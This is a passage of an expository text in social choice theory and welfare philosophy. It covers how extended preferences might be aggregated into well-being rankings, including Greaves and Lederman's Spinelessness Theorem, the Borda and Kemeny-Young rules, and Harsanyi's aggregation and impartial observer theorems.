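If Olga and Neil can rank the same lives differently, deriving well-being from extended preferences requires an aggregation rule that turns a profile of extended preferences into one overall ranking $R$ of extended alternatives by well-being. This is Arrow's problem of combining individual rankings, with possible lives in place of candidates.

Adler's Pooling Rule is the cautious answer. Social choice theorists call it the Strong Pareto Rule or the unanimity rule:

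$$xRy \text{ if and only if } xR_iy \text{ for every person } i.$$

If a million people prefer $x$ to $y$, one dissenter is enough to make the two lives incomparable. Her preference stops $x$ from being at least as good as $y$, and the others' preferences stop $y$ from being at least as good as $x$.

A smaller profile will be useful for testing other rules. Seven people rank three lives from best to worst:

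- Three people: $a, b, c$
- Two people: $b, c, a$
- Two people: $c, a, b$

Five of the seven prefer $a$ to $b$, five prefer $b$ to $c$, and four prefer $c$ to $a$, so majority preferences cycle. The Strong Pareto Rule ranks none of the three pairs, since in each pair some people prefer one option and others prefer the other.

A person has a veto over a pair of lives if, whenever she strictly prefers one to the other, the overall ranking does not place the other strictly higher. In symbols, if $xP_iy$, then not $yPx$. A rule is spineless on a set $Z$ of extended alternatives if every person has a veto over every pair in $Z$. The Strong Pareto Rule is spineless on the set of all extended alternatives, and Greaves and Lederman blame this feature for the rule's massive incomparability.

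A veto in this sense blocks only strict comparisons, so a rule could treat disagreement as a tie. Amartya Sen's Pareto extension rule does this by making $x$ at least as good as $y$ if somebody prefers $x$ or if everybody likes $x$ at least as much. But suppose that $a^*$ is the life $a$ with one more scoop of ice cream, which all seven people consider a slight improvement, and that the two people who rank $b$ first still do. The rule then makes $b$ exactly as good as both $a$ and $a^*$, even though $a^*$ is better than $a$, so such ties are hardly more informative than incomparability.

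Vetoes cause trouble in politics too. The philosopher Allan Gibbard wrote in a 1969–70 paper that if everyone has a veto, "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy" (quoted in Duddy and Piggins, 2016, *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*). A small committee might tolerate that, but extended preferences were supposed to let us compare well-being between people, so a theory that allows almost no such comparisons fails at its purpose.

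### Which of Arrow's conditions still make sense

The obvious response is to look for a stronger rule. Arrow's theorem limits the options, but several of its conditions suit governments better than they suit theories of well-being. Greaves and Lederman keep the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and weaken or drop most of the rest.

They drop completeness. A government has reason to want a ranking of all its options because it needs a plan for every contingency, but nobody has to decide whether Cleopatra was better off than Shakespeare. It is plausible that some pairs of lives are incomparable. The objection to the Strong Pareto Rule was that it makes almost all pairs incomparable.

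Unrestricted domain is too strong because some rankings of lives may be irrational. Greaves and Lederman replace it with sufficient diversity, which applies to a set $Z$ of extended alternatives. It requires that, for any four members of $Z$ and any list of $n$ orderings of those four, one for each person, some admissible profile contains exactly those orderings. Neither this condition nor the theorem's conclusion applies to lives outside $Z$.

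Greaves and Lederman also weaken transitivity to quasi-transitivity, which requires only strict betterness to be transitive. People sometimes defend this weaker condition with examples such as sugar in coffee, where someone might be indifferent between neighbouring amounts but not between the smallest and the largest. Greaves and Lederman don't accept these examples, but they use quasi-transitivity because a theorem with weaker assumptions is harder to reject.

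Anonymity replaces non-dictatorship as a more general requirement that the rule treat people equally. In voting theory, anonymity means that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. This would be too strict for extended preferences. It seems reasonable to give Olga's preferences extra weight when we compare her possible lives, and in that case swapping her ranking with Neil's should matter. Fairness requires only that Neil's preferences get the same extra weight when we compare his possible lives.

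So the new condition exchanges Olga and Neil everywhere at once, both as the people who have the preferences and as the people whose lives are in the ranking. Let $\pi$ be any reshuffling of people. It sends the extended alternative $(w,i)$ to $(\pi(w),\pi(i))$, where $\pi(w)$ is a world just like $w$ except that people have changed places according to $\pi$. Anonymity requires that

$$f(\pi(R_1,\ldots,R_n))=\pi(f(R_1,\ldots,R_n)).$$

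In words, we must get the same result whether we reshuffle people before or after aggregating. The condition makes sense on $Z$ only if $Z$ is closed under reshuffling. For example, if $Z$ contains Olga's life in some situation, it must also contain Neil's life in the corresponding situation.

### The Spinelessness Theorem

Greaves and Lederman prove that these weaker conditions still lead to vetoes for everyone.

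Suppose an aggregation rule for rational extended preferences satisfies the Pareto principle and independence, and its overall rankings are always reflexive and quasi-transitive. According to the Spinelessness Theorem, if $Z$ is sufficiently diverse and the rule is anonymous on $Z$, then the rule is spineless on $Z$.

Most of the proof comes from Weymark's *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (1984). It begins like the proof of Arrow's theorem. The group of all $n$ people is decisive by the Pareto principle. The spreading step (the field expansion lemma) still works because it involves at most four alternatives at a time and uses only the transitivity of strict preference. So a group whose preference prevails on one pair when everyone else has the opposite preference is decisive on every pair.

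The shrinking step no longer works. It relied on the claim that if society does not prefer $z$ to $y$, then it ranks $y$ at least as high as $z$. Without completeness, the two might be incomparable. Decisive groups therefore don't have to shrink to a single dictator, but they do shrink to an oligarchy, a decisive group whose members all have vetoes. The rest of the proof has three steps:

1. There is an oligarchy. Let $G$ be a smallest decisive group, and suppose that some of its members prefer $x$ to $y$ but the overall ranking puts $y$ above $x$. Call these members $A$ and the rest of the group $B$. There must be somebody in $B$, since otherwise all of $G$ would prefer $x$ and would get its way. Without changing how anyone ranks $x$ and $y$, let the members of $A$ rank a third life $w$ between them, let the members of $B$ rank $w$ below both, and let everyone outside $G$ rank $w$ above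 both. By independence, $y$ is still above $x$. All of $G$ prefers $x$ to $w$, so $x$ is above $w$, and by quasi-transitivity $y$ is above $w$. But only the members of $B$ prefer $y$ to $w$. They have prevailed against everyone else, so $B$ is decisive, although $G$ was supposed to be a smallest decisive group.
2. There is only one. If there were two oligarchies, one would have a member whom the other lacks. Let everyone in the other oligarchy prefer $x$ to $y$, and let this person prefer $y$ to $x$. Then $x$ must be better, because a decisive group prefers it, and cannot be better, because someone with a veto objects.
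3. It contains everyone. If the oligarchy left somebody out, we could exchange that person with one of its members. By anonymity, the resulting group would be a second oligarchy, which we have just ruled out.

The first step assumes a finite population, since an infinite one may have no smallest decisive group.

Weymark also shows how the outcome depends on what else we require of the overall ranking. If it must be fully transitive but can be incomplete, two members of the oligarchy who disagree about a pair of lives make that pair incomparable. If it must be complete but only quasi-transitive, their disagreement makes the lives rank equally. If it must be both complete and fully transitive, the oligarchy has one member, who is Arrow's dictator. For fully transitive rankings, a smaller oligarchy leaves fewer pairs incomparable but gives fewer people a say.

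In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) reached a similar result while working on another problem. Some philosophers hold that moral facts depend on what a community of idealised advisers would prefer, and Adler asks what the moral facts would be if the advisers disagreed. He assumes the ordinary form of anonymity, independence, a transitive overall ranking and two mild Pareto conditions. If there are at least three options and the advisers could have any transitive preferences, complete or not, only the unanimity rule satisfies these assumptions. So the Pooling Rule is better supported than its results suggest, at least for anyone who accepts independence.

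### Why utilities don't help

Besides ranking lives, Makena had preferences between lotteries, which gave her a utility of 1 for being herself with meat and 0.8 for being Laurence with fish. A rule that used everyone's utilities would have more information than one that used only their rankings.

But Sen's result about ordinary utilities holds for extended ones too. If the choice of each person's zero and unit makes no difference, and independence limits the comparison of $x$ and $y$ to people's utilities for those two, then the comparison depends only on which of the two each person prefers, if either. To prove it, take two lists of utility functions, $u=(u_1,\ldots,u_n)$ and $v=(v_1,\ldots,v_n)$, that agree on this for every person. For each person who isn't indifferent, let

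$$a_i=\frac{v_i(x)-v_i(y)}{u_i(x)-u_i(y)}, \qquad b_i=v_i(x)-a_iu_i(x).$$

The number $a_i$ is positive because both differences have the same sign. For anyone who is indifferent, let $a_i=1$ and choose $b_i$ in the same way. The rescaled $u$ matches $v$ at both $x$ and $y$. Rescaling doesn't change the overall ranking, so by independence $u$ and $v$ must produce the same overall ranking of $x$ and $y$. In Makena's case, multiplying by 4 and subtracting 3.1 turns 1 and 0.8 into 0.9 and 0.1, so the rule treats a slight preference the same as a strong one.

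Extended preferences were meant to put different people on one scale, but the zero and the unit matter again when those preferences differ. Makena's utilities put her and Laurence on one scale, Laurence's utilities put them on another, and we have no way to convert one scale into the other. We therefore have to compare two people's judgements about their lives in order to compare the lives themselves.

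### Limiting disagreement

The theorem matters only if people could disagree enough to make some large set $Z$ sufficiently diverse. Whether they could disagree that much depends partly on whose preferences count.

One proposal is to aggregate all the extended preferences that it would be rational to have, whether or not anyone has them. There may then be only one profile to consider, in which case sufficient diversity fails. But on a thin account of rationality, the reverse of any rational ranking of lives is also rational. Every preference for $x$ over $y$ is then matched by one for $y$ over $x$, and it is hard to see how the preferences alone could make either life better than the other. The proposal also departs from the idea that Jane's well-being depends on what Jane actually wants, or would want if she were well informed.

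Sufficient diversity is about which profiles could have arisen, so it isn't refuted even if only actual people's idealised preferences count and, as may happen, these agree quite a lot. A theorist might reply that a rule for our world needs to handle only our profile, and that other worlds can have their own rules. Greaves and Lederman answer by combining these rules into one. For each world $w$, let $f_w$ be its rule and $R_w$ its profile. If well-being depends on preferences, two worlds with the same profile must have the same facts about well-being. We can then define a master rule that assigns $f_w(R_w)$ to each profile $R_w$. This rule has to cover every possible profile, and the Spinelessness Theorem applies to it.

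Adler rules out a similar escape for moral preferences. All the advisers would presumably agree about three options that differ only in how many babies someone tortures, but they could easily disagree about whether an injury, a loss of liberty or a period of pain is worst. Majority voting might work well for some sets of options where disagreement is limited. But Adler also requires that if the advisers rank two sets of options in the same pattern, the overall rankings have the same pattern too. So once some set of three options permits every kind of disagreement, the unanimity rule applies to all sets of three.

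Harsanyi's principle of acceptance limits disagreement in a more targeted way, by requiring everyone to defer to Olga about Olga's possible lives and to Neil about Neil's, but it doesn't limit disagreement about comparisons between people. Let $Z$ contain one possible life for each of at least four people. Acceptance allows every ranking of these lives, so the first two steps of the proof still hold and some group has vetoes over all of them. Anonymity doesn't apply directly, because $Z$ isn't closed under reshuffling, but it would be hard to justify leaving anyone out of the group.

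### Weaker kinds of betterness

Quasi-transitivity is easier to question. One could require only that strict betterness never forms a cycle. That is enough to ensure every finite set of lives contains at least one that no other in the set is better than, and it protects people from money pumps, in which someone pays for a series of trades and ends up where she started.

The seven-person profile shows what such a ranking might look like. Suppose one life is better than another when more than two thirds of those who aren't indifferent prefer it. Then $a$ is better than $b$ and $b$ is better than $c$, each by five votes to two. Only four of the seven prefer $c$ to $a$, so there is no cycle, but $a$ isn't better than $c$ either.

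The two-thirds threshold works for three alternatives. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley 2021) explains that for $m$ alternatives the required share must be above $(m-1)/m$, and that any lower threshold that permits more strict comparisons leads to cycles. This is a problem for extended preferences, because there are at least as many extended alternatives as people. With two possible worlds and seven people, there are 14 extended alternatives, so the threshold is 13/14, and one dissenter among the seven can block any comparison.

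Other rules face the same difficulty. Blau and Deb proved in 1977 that when there are at least as many alternatives as people, an acyclic rule gives someone a veto if it satisfies independence, never counts extra support against an alternative, and treats all alternatives alike. Greaves and Lederman reply that a rule for extended preferences need not treat all alternatives alike, since Olga's preferences may deserve extra weight when both lives are Olga's, but not when one is Neil's. An acyclic rule could therefore avoid being spineless. They still find the approach unattractive, because it is hard to believe that $a$ could be better than $b$, and $b$ better than $c$, without $a$ being better than $c$.

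Duddy and Piggins suggest making betterness a matter of degree. Under their proportional rule, the degree to which $x$ is better than $y$ is roughly the proportion of people who prefer $x$. In the seven-person profile, $a$ is better than $b$ to degree 5/7. A lone dissenter, such as the eccentric who would rather have been a Roman slave, can keep the degree below 1 but can't reduce it to 0, which seems sensible.

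The drawback again concerns transitivity. If five of the seven prefer $a$ to $b$ and five prefer $b$ to $c$, at least three have both preferences, so $a$ is better than $c$ to degree 3/7 or more. With majorities of four out of seven, this lower limit drops to 1/7, and if the two shares add up to 1 or less, it is 0. Duddy and Piggins prove that the full veto returns under a stricter form of transitivity, where two positive degrees always combine into a positive degree.

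### Giving up independence

Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up independence instead. They know of no good argument for independence in this setting. Voting theorists worry that without it people can gain by misreporting their preferences, but that worry doesn't apply here because the question is how well-being depends on people's actual preferences.

Adler finds independence more plausible. He thinks it would be odd if a policy that increases happiness at the expense of liberty became morally better than its rival just because the government was also considering a health policy. This example shows that the set of available options should not affect which option is better. But the set of extended alternatives already contains every possible life, and independence is the different and less obvious claim that the comparison of two lives must not depend on what people think of a third.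 Adler allows that we might reject independence, despite its appeal, once we see that it leads to the unanimity rule.

Holliday and Kelley offer a positive reason to reject independence. Suppose that two of three people rank the lives $a, b, c$ and the third ranks them $b, a, c$. It seems reasonable to put $a$ above $b$. Now suppose that the three rankings are $a, b, c$; $b, c, a$; and $c, a, b$. The vote between $a$ and $b$ is still two to one, but the new profile is symmetrical, so a rule that treats people alike and lives alike can't rank one life above another without producing a cycle. If the rule puts $a$ above $b$ in the first profile, it therefore has to violate independence to avoid a cycle in the second.

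#### Borda scores

The Borda count violates independence and isn't spineless. If first place earns three points, second two and third one, then in the seven-person profile $a$ gets 15 points, $b$ 14 and $c$ 13. Greaves and Lederman object that the Borda count abandons the reason for using extended preferences. If a life's position in someone's ranking matters so much, we could compare Olga and Neil by the positions of their lives in their own ordinary rankings, without ever asking what it would be like to be someone else.

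Borda scores also depend on how finely we divide up lives. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin 2024) gives an example in which 45 per cent of people rank $x, z, y$ and 55 per cent rank $y, x, z$. For every hundred people, $x$ gets 245 points and $y$ gets 210. If we leave out $z$, $y$ beats $x$ by 155 to 145. Both groups rank $z$ just below $x$, so we could think of it as the same life with one fewer scoop of ice cream. Listing that minor variant separately reverses the comparison. Unlike with candidates in an election, there seems to be no correct number of possible lives.

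Maskin defends Borda's use of the alternatives ranked between $x$ and $y$ as evidence of how strongly someone prefers one to the other. He therefore weakens independence so that it applies only if each person also keeps the same number of alternatives between $x$ and $y$. Together with several conditions that nearly all voting rules meet, this weaker condition singles out the Borda count. Maskin assumed a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite electorates. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies other rules that satisfy the weaker condition. Maskin's result doesn't force a defender of extended preferences to adopt Borda scores, because one of his conditions requires the rule to treat all alternatives alike.

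#### Normalised utilities

If people have extended utilities, we could put them on a common scale and add them up. The zero-one rule sets each person's worst alternative at 0 and best at 1. Another approach is to give everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Suppose that Olga and Neil assign these utilities to three lives:

| Life | Olga | Neil | Zero-one total | Total with equal variances |
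|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.45 |
| $y$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.12 |
| $z$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.35 |

For the last column, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which is 0.408 for Olga and 0.471 for Neil. The zero-one rule makes $x$ and $y$ equally good, but equalizing the variances makes $x$ better. If Neil's utility for $z$ dropped to 0.5, his standard deviation would match Olga's and $x$ and $y$ would be equally good under both rules, even though nobody had changed their mind about $x$ or $y$.

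Greaves and Lederman discuss such rules mainly as ways to compare people by their ordinary utilities, without extended preferences. Kate may care far more than John about ice cream. If we scale their utilities over flavours alone, the best and worst flavours count equally for both. If we scale over everything conceivable, the totals depend on what counts as conceivable. The choice of method is also arbitrary without an argument for one over the others. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended scaling utilities to equal variance, though in work on moral uncertainty.

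The complaint about Kate and John is weaker when we normalise extended utilities, because Olga and Neil are then judging lives, and giving their judgements equal weight doesn't imply that they have equal amounts at stake. The other two complaints remain. So does the one about Borda, since someone who trusts normalisation could apply it to ordinary utilities from the start.

#### The Kemeny-Young rule

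Greaves and Lederman think that the Kemeny-Young rule is a more promising model. For each possible overall ranking, we count disagreements. There is one disagreement whenever a person prefers $x$ to $y$ and the overall ranking has them the other way round. The rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements in total. Here are the counts for the seven-person profile, before and after everyone moves $b$ to the bottom:

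| Overall ranking | Original profile | With $b$ at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | 8 | 11 |
| $a, c, b$ | 11 | 4 |
| $b, a, c$ | 11 | 18 |
| $b, c, a$ | 10 | 17 |
| $c, a, b$ | 10 | 3 |
| $c, b, a$ | 13 | 10 |

The rule initially picks $a, b, c$, with 8 disagreements. Two people disagree with this ranking about $a$ and $b$, two about $b$ and $c$, and four about $a$ and $c$. When $b$ moves to the bottom, the rule picks $c, a, b$. This violates independence, because $c$ has overtaken $a$ although nobody has changed their ranking of those two lives. Greaves and Lederman note that the rule meets all the other conditions of their theorem, and they see no reason to expect it to be spineless on a troublingly large set.

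Maskin's argument about strength of preference can't justify all of this breach. Suppose only the two people who rank $b, c, a$ move $b$ to the bottom. Everyone still has the same number of lives between $a$ and $c$. The Borda count keeps $a$ above $c$, by 17 points to 15, but the Kemeny-Young rule switches to $c, a, b$, with 6 disagreements. The two rules are more closely related than this suggests, since Lederer derives positional scoring rules, such as Borda's, and Kemeny's rule from a shared set of consistency conditions. But a defender of Kemeny-Young needs some other reason why opinions about $b$ should affect how $a$ compares with $c$.

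#### A more modest breach

Holliday and Kelley propose separating the advantage of one alternative over another from the standard that the advantage has to exceed. The advantage depends only on how people rank the pair, for example on the margin between the two camps, while the standard may depend on the rest of the profile. With the same votes on the pair, such a rule can leave $x$ and $y$ unranked in one profile and rank them in another, but it can never reverse their order.

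One such rule, based on the covering relation, makes $x$ better than $y$ if a majority prefers $x$ to $y$ and every alternative that beats $x$ by a majority also beats $y$. In the original seven-person profile, it ranks no life above another. For instance, $a$ beats $b$ but doesn't rank above it, because $c$ beats $a$ and doesn't beat $b$. When everyone moves $b$ to the bottom, the cycle disappears and the rule ranks $c$ first, then $a$, then $b$.

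The covering rule avoids several faults of the earlier rules. It always makes betterness transitive. When majority preferences are transitive, its ranking matches them, even if there is a lone dissenter. Unlike Borda scores, it doesn't use positions in a ranking, so it doesn't make extended preferences redundant. The number of lives it would leave incomparable depends on how often real extended preferences produce cycles, which might be often with a vast number of possible lives.

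Majority rule, Borda and Kemeny-Young share another problem. As they stand, they give Olga's preferences about her own life no special weight. If most people would rather be Olga the banker than Olga the academic, the rules may rank banking as better for her whatever she prefers. Unless acceptance guarantees that the others will defer to her, this conflicts with a theory of well-being as preference satisfaction.

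We could adjust the Kemeny-Young rule by counting a disagreement with someone about her own possible lives as $k$ disagreements, where $k$ is greater than 1. Anonymity allows this if $k$ is the same for everyone. In the profile that produced a cycle in the previous section, Olga and Neil each have more talent for the career that the other wants. Adopting Olga's ranking produces $k+3$ disagreements, because Neil disagrees with her about four pairs and one of them concerns his own life. Adopting Neil's ranking produces the same number. Any ranking that respects both people's preferences about their own lives produces at least 6 disagreements and violates a preference that they share. So if $k$ is below 3, the rule overrides one person's preference about their own life, and if $k$ is above 3, it violates the Pareto principle. Dropping independence avoids the Spinelessness Theorem but doesn't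 remove this conflict, because the proof that the conflict exists doesn't use independence.

Even without the conflict, the Kemeny-Young rule would be only a model for the kind of rule needed. It requires a finite number of alternatives and some way to break ties, and it yields a ranking, which doesn't show how much one person gains compared with another. Greaves and Lederman propose looking for a version that takes extended utilities as input and produces a utility function. They also considered rules by Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, which compare allocations of goods with an equal division, but possible lives have no equivalent of an equal division. If the overall ranking is to cover lotteries and obey the expected-utility axioms, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the result must be a weighted sum of people's extended utilities. The task is then to say how the weights should depend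 on the profile.

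## Lotteries with agreed probabilities

The last section ended with a weighted sum of utilities whose weights nobody had chosen. That sum comes from John Harsanyi's theorem, one of the few positive results in a field full of impossibility theorems. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, applied unanimity to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes. Under this condition, which economists call ex ante Pareto, if everyone ranks two uncertain prospects the same way before the outcomes are known, society ranks them that way too. Everyone also accepts the same probabilities, as with a fair coin, so people can disagree about what they want but not about how likely each outcome is.

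### The aggregation theorem

Let $X$ be a finite set of outcomes. Each person $i$ has expected-utility preferences over lotteries on $X$, represented by $u_i$, and society's ranking of the same lotteries also obeys the expected-utility axioms and has the utility function $u_0$. Suppose that Pareto indifference holds, so that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Then there are numbers $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ and $b$ such that, for every outcome $x$,

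$$u_0(x)=a_1u_1(x)+\cdots+a_nu_n(x)+b.$$

The constant $b$ does not affect the ranking. The converse also holds, since anyone who ranks lotteries by such a sum is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everybody else is.

We have not assumed that utilities should be added, so the sum needs explaining. The following proof simplifies an argument that Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) use for a more general result in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*. We treat each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. If $p$ and $q$ are lotteries, their difference $d=p-q$ is also a list, whose entries add up to zero because the probabilities in each lottery add up to one. Person $i$ is indifferent between $p$ and $q$ exactly when $\sum_x d(x)u_i(x)=0$, or geometrically, when $d$ is perpendicular to $u_i$.

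1. Every list $d$ whose entries add up to zero is a multiple of the difference between two lotteries. To find them, start with the lottery that makes all outcomes equally likely and add a small enough multiple of $d$. Let $e$ be the list $(1,\ldots,1)$. Pareto indifference now means that any $d$ perpendicular to $e$ and to every $u_i$ is perpendicular to $u_0$ as well.
2. Split $u_0$ into two parts, $s$ and $r$. The first part, $s$, is a weighted sum of $u_1,\ldots,u_n$ and $e$, and the remainder $r$ is perpendicular to all of them. This is like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane.
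3. By step 1, $r$ is perpendicular to $u_0$. But $u_0=s+r$ and $r$ is perpendicular to $s$, so $\sum_x r(x)u_0(x)=\sum_x r(x)^2$. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. So there is no remainder, and $u_0$ is a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a multiple of $e$, which is the constant.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* proves that rules that only slightly violate Pareto indifference are still close to a weighted sum, so the theorem doesn't depend on respecting unanimity exactly.

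### Protecting the worst off

Suppose Ann and Bob have one concert ticket. Ann can have it, Bob can have it, or they can share it and each hear half the concert. Their utilities are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, with Ann's first. If they toss a coin for the ticket, each has an expected utility of 0.5, so each is indifferent between tossing the coin and sharing. By Pareto indifference, society must be indifferent too.

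Suppose a society judges each outcome by its lowest utility and maximises the expected value of that number. Sharing scores 0.5, but the coin toss scores 0 because somebody gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. This society therefore prefers sharing, which breaks Pareto indifference. The conflict is worse if sharing gives each person slightly less, 0.49, because Ann and Bob then both prefer the coin toss and society still makes them share.

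A defender of the worst off might instead calculate each person's expected utility first and then take the lower of the two. The coin toss scores 0.5, the same as sharing, so Pareto indifference is satisfied. But giving the ticket to Ann and giving it to Bob both score 0, so a coin toss between two equally good outcomes ranks above either of them. This violates the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. The economist Peter Diamond thought that a fair society should violate it in such cases. Either way, caring about the lowest utility means giving up one of Harsanyi's premises.

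### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference allows all the weights to be negative. For example, a society that always prefers the lottery with lower total utility is still indifferent whenever everyone is. We can rule this out by requiring society to like $p$ at least as much as $q$ whenever everybody does. We can then choose weights that are all zero or positive. The proof is similar, but it uses a separating plane. If $u_0$ lay outside the set of permitted sums, a plane would separate it from that set, and the direction perpendicular to the plane would give us lotteries $p$ and $q$ such that everyone liked $p$ at least as much as $q$ but society preferred $q$.

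A weight of 1 for Ann and 0 for everybody else still satisfies this condition, and makes Ann a dictator. Strong Pareto also excludes this case, because it adds that society strictly prefers $p$ to $q$ if everyone likes $p$ at least as much as $q$ and someone strictly prefers $p$. We can then choose weights that are all positive, in the version of the theorem that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) state in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*.

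The weights may not be unique. With the concert ticket, Ann's and Bob's utilities always add up to 1. Weights of 1 and 1 with no constant give all three outcomes a social utility of 1, but so do weights of $-1$ and $-1$ with a constant of 2. If somebody might also lose the ticket, so that $(0,0)$ is possible, this choice disappears, because society's preferences between losing the ticket and giving it to either person fix the ratio of the weights. In general, the weights for given utility functions are unique exactly when no one's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant.

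### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had reached a sum of utilities by another route two years earlier. His impartial observer theorem imagines someone who ranks lotteries over extended alternatives. To judge a social policy impartially, the observer supposes that she has the same chance of being each of the $n$ people. Let $v(x,i)$ be her utility for being person $i$ in world $x$. If a policy leads to world $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its value to her is

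$$V(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_x p(x)\,v(x,i).$$

So far this is only the definition of expected utility applied to an unusual lottery. The principle of acceptance links it to other people's preferences by requiring the observer to rank lotteries about being $i$ exactly as $i$ does. Greaves shows in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that her utilities for being $i$ then form one of $i$'s own expected-utility functions. $V$ is therefore the average of people's expected utilities. If acceptance fails, $V$ instead averages the observer's own evaluations of everybody's lives, and she could be impartial in this sense while recommending policies that nobody wants.

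The theorem's proof concerns one observer at a time, so it doesn't require people to share extended preferences, but its moral use does. Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish, but the kitchen can cook only one dish for both of them. On Makena's extended utilities, meat is worth 1 to her and 0.5 to Laurence, an average of 0.75, while fish is worth 0 to her and 0.8 to him, an average of 0.4. As an impartial observer, she recommends meat. Laurence may have the opposite view of who has more at stake, assigning 1 to being himself with fish, 0.8 to being Makena with meat, 0.5 to being Makena with fish and 0 to being himself with meat. He then recommends fish, by 0.75 to 0.4. Each accepts the other's taste and assumes an equal chance of being either person, yet they disagree about what is best for the two of them.

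Harsanyi answered that an observer who fully takes on Laurence's position also takes on his preferences. He called this the similarity postulate and, according to Gandjour, defended it as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis. That defence may justify a working assumption about people we know little about, but it doesn't help much once we know that Makena and Laurence disagree.

The aggregation theorem avoids this difficulty because it involves no imagined chance of being somebody else. Harsanyi called its philosophical assumptions "almost trivial", though he thought we learn less from it about the nature of morality. The theorem also can't determine how much each person should count.

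### What the weights leave open

Doubling all of Ann's utilities and halving her weight leaves society's ranking unchanged. We can turn any positive weights into 1 by rescaling each person's utilities, so an unweighted sum is not by itself evidence of equal treatment. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* adds that the theorem could not guarantee equal weights unless the utility scales already had meaning. The theorem requires society to act as if it had an exchange rate between Ann's utility and Bob's, but any positive rate meets this requirement.

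Some critics find the argument circular, because a society can't weigh Ann's gain against Bob's loss unless comparisons between them make sense. Mongin (1994) reports in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that John Broome admitted this assumption and traced it to completeness. If society can rank every pair of prospects, it can rank those that are better for Ann and worse for Bob. The theorem adds that society makes the comparison by adding up gains and losses. Mongin thinks completeness is only one of several assumptions responsible, since a society that ranked only some of these conflicts would also be comparing people. Broome wrote that "it would be remarkable if a formal argument could establish a moral theory," and he thought that this one did not.

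### Do the utilities measure well-being?

Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to maximise the sum of well-being. Harsanyi's theorem gives a sum of numbers that represent people's choices between gambles. Amartya Sen objected that these numbers have no independent meaning as amounts of well-being, and concluded that Harsanyi had shown how to represent a ranking but had not defended utilitarianism. John Weymark made the related point that we can square or stretch the expected utilities of lotteries and still order the lotteries correctly. Society's utility is then no longer a plain sum of individual utilities, so the sum in Harsanyi's theorem reflects a choice of notation.

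The difference can affect policy. Suppose that well-being has its own scale, and that Ann and Bob are both cautious about risks to it, with each person's utility equal to the square root of their well-being. One policy gives them well-being of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. A classical utilitarian prefers the first because total well-being is 100 rather than 72. The sum of their utilities is 10 under the first and 12 under the second, so a society that follows Harsanyi with equal weights prefers the second and appears to care about equality, although it only adds up utilities.

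Harsanyi replied that if society maximises a weighted sum of utilities, then refusing to call those utilities people's welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This doesn't answer Sen's point that the ranking of the two policies above depends on what we add up.

Fleurbaey and Mongin have a better reply, and it starts by granting Sen an independent measure of well-being. Let $w_i$ be person $i$'s well-being, and assume that everyone prefers sure outcomes that give them more of it. A classical utilitarian ranks sure outcomes by $w_1+\cdots+w_n$. Now assume that we can extend his ranking to lotteries so that it obeys the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must also follow a weighted sum of people's utilities. The same ranking of sure outcomes therefore has two additive descriptions, which means that

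$$f(w_1+\cdots+w_n)=f_1(w_1)+\cdots+f_n(w_n),$$

where $f$ is an increasing function and $f_i$ turns $i$'s well-being into her weighted utility. If people's levels of well-being can vary independently, the only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are straight lines with a common slope. Utility and well-being then differ only in their zero and unit, and anybody else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must maximise a weighted sum of well-being.

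In the square-root example, the classical utilitarian is indifferent between giving Ann and Bob 100 and 0, 0 and 100, or 50 each. If he also maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, his indifference between the first two outcomes means that both weights are the same number $b$. The first outcome is then worth $10b$ and the third about $14.1b$, so they can be equally good only if $b$ is zero, which would mean he gives no weight to either person's utility. His ranking therefore has no extension of the required kind.

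Such a utilitarian could still maximise expected total well-being, but he would then prefer a coin toss between 100 for Ann and 100 for Bob to a policy that gives them 49 each. Ann and Bob would both prefer the 49, which has a utility of 7, to a gamble with an expected utility of 5. So he can keep his own measure of well-being only if he overrules people who agree about a risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin regard rejecting the Pareto or expected-utility conditions on their merits as a serious option. But someone who does so finds fault with Harsanyi's premises, and no longer needs to argue that Harsanyi's conclusion is irrelevant to utilitarianism.

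Greaves doubts that there was ever an independent measure of well-being. She compares asking how large a difference in well-being is with asking whether one cube is "twice as big" as another, which could mean twice the width, the area of each face or the volume. Before decision theory, people who spoke of well-being had no settled way of measuring differences in it, though they did think that some differences were larger than others. For example, a hundred dollars does more for someone very poor than for someone comfortable. On this view, Harsanyi gave a vague word one reasonable precise meaning and then asked whether utilitarianism was true in that sense. Greaves concedes that Sen and Weymark would be right if "well-being" already had a different precise meaning, such as the number of distinguishable steps of pleasure between two states.

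This rules out a scale made simply by taking square roots of utilities. It is less convincing against Sen, who held that he could judge differences in welfare by introspection. Many people think they can tell that they are being cautious about their well-being, rather than just choosing what gives them the most on average. If they are right, they have some grasp of amounts of well-being that doesn't depend on their choices between gambles.

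### One profile or many

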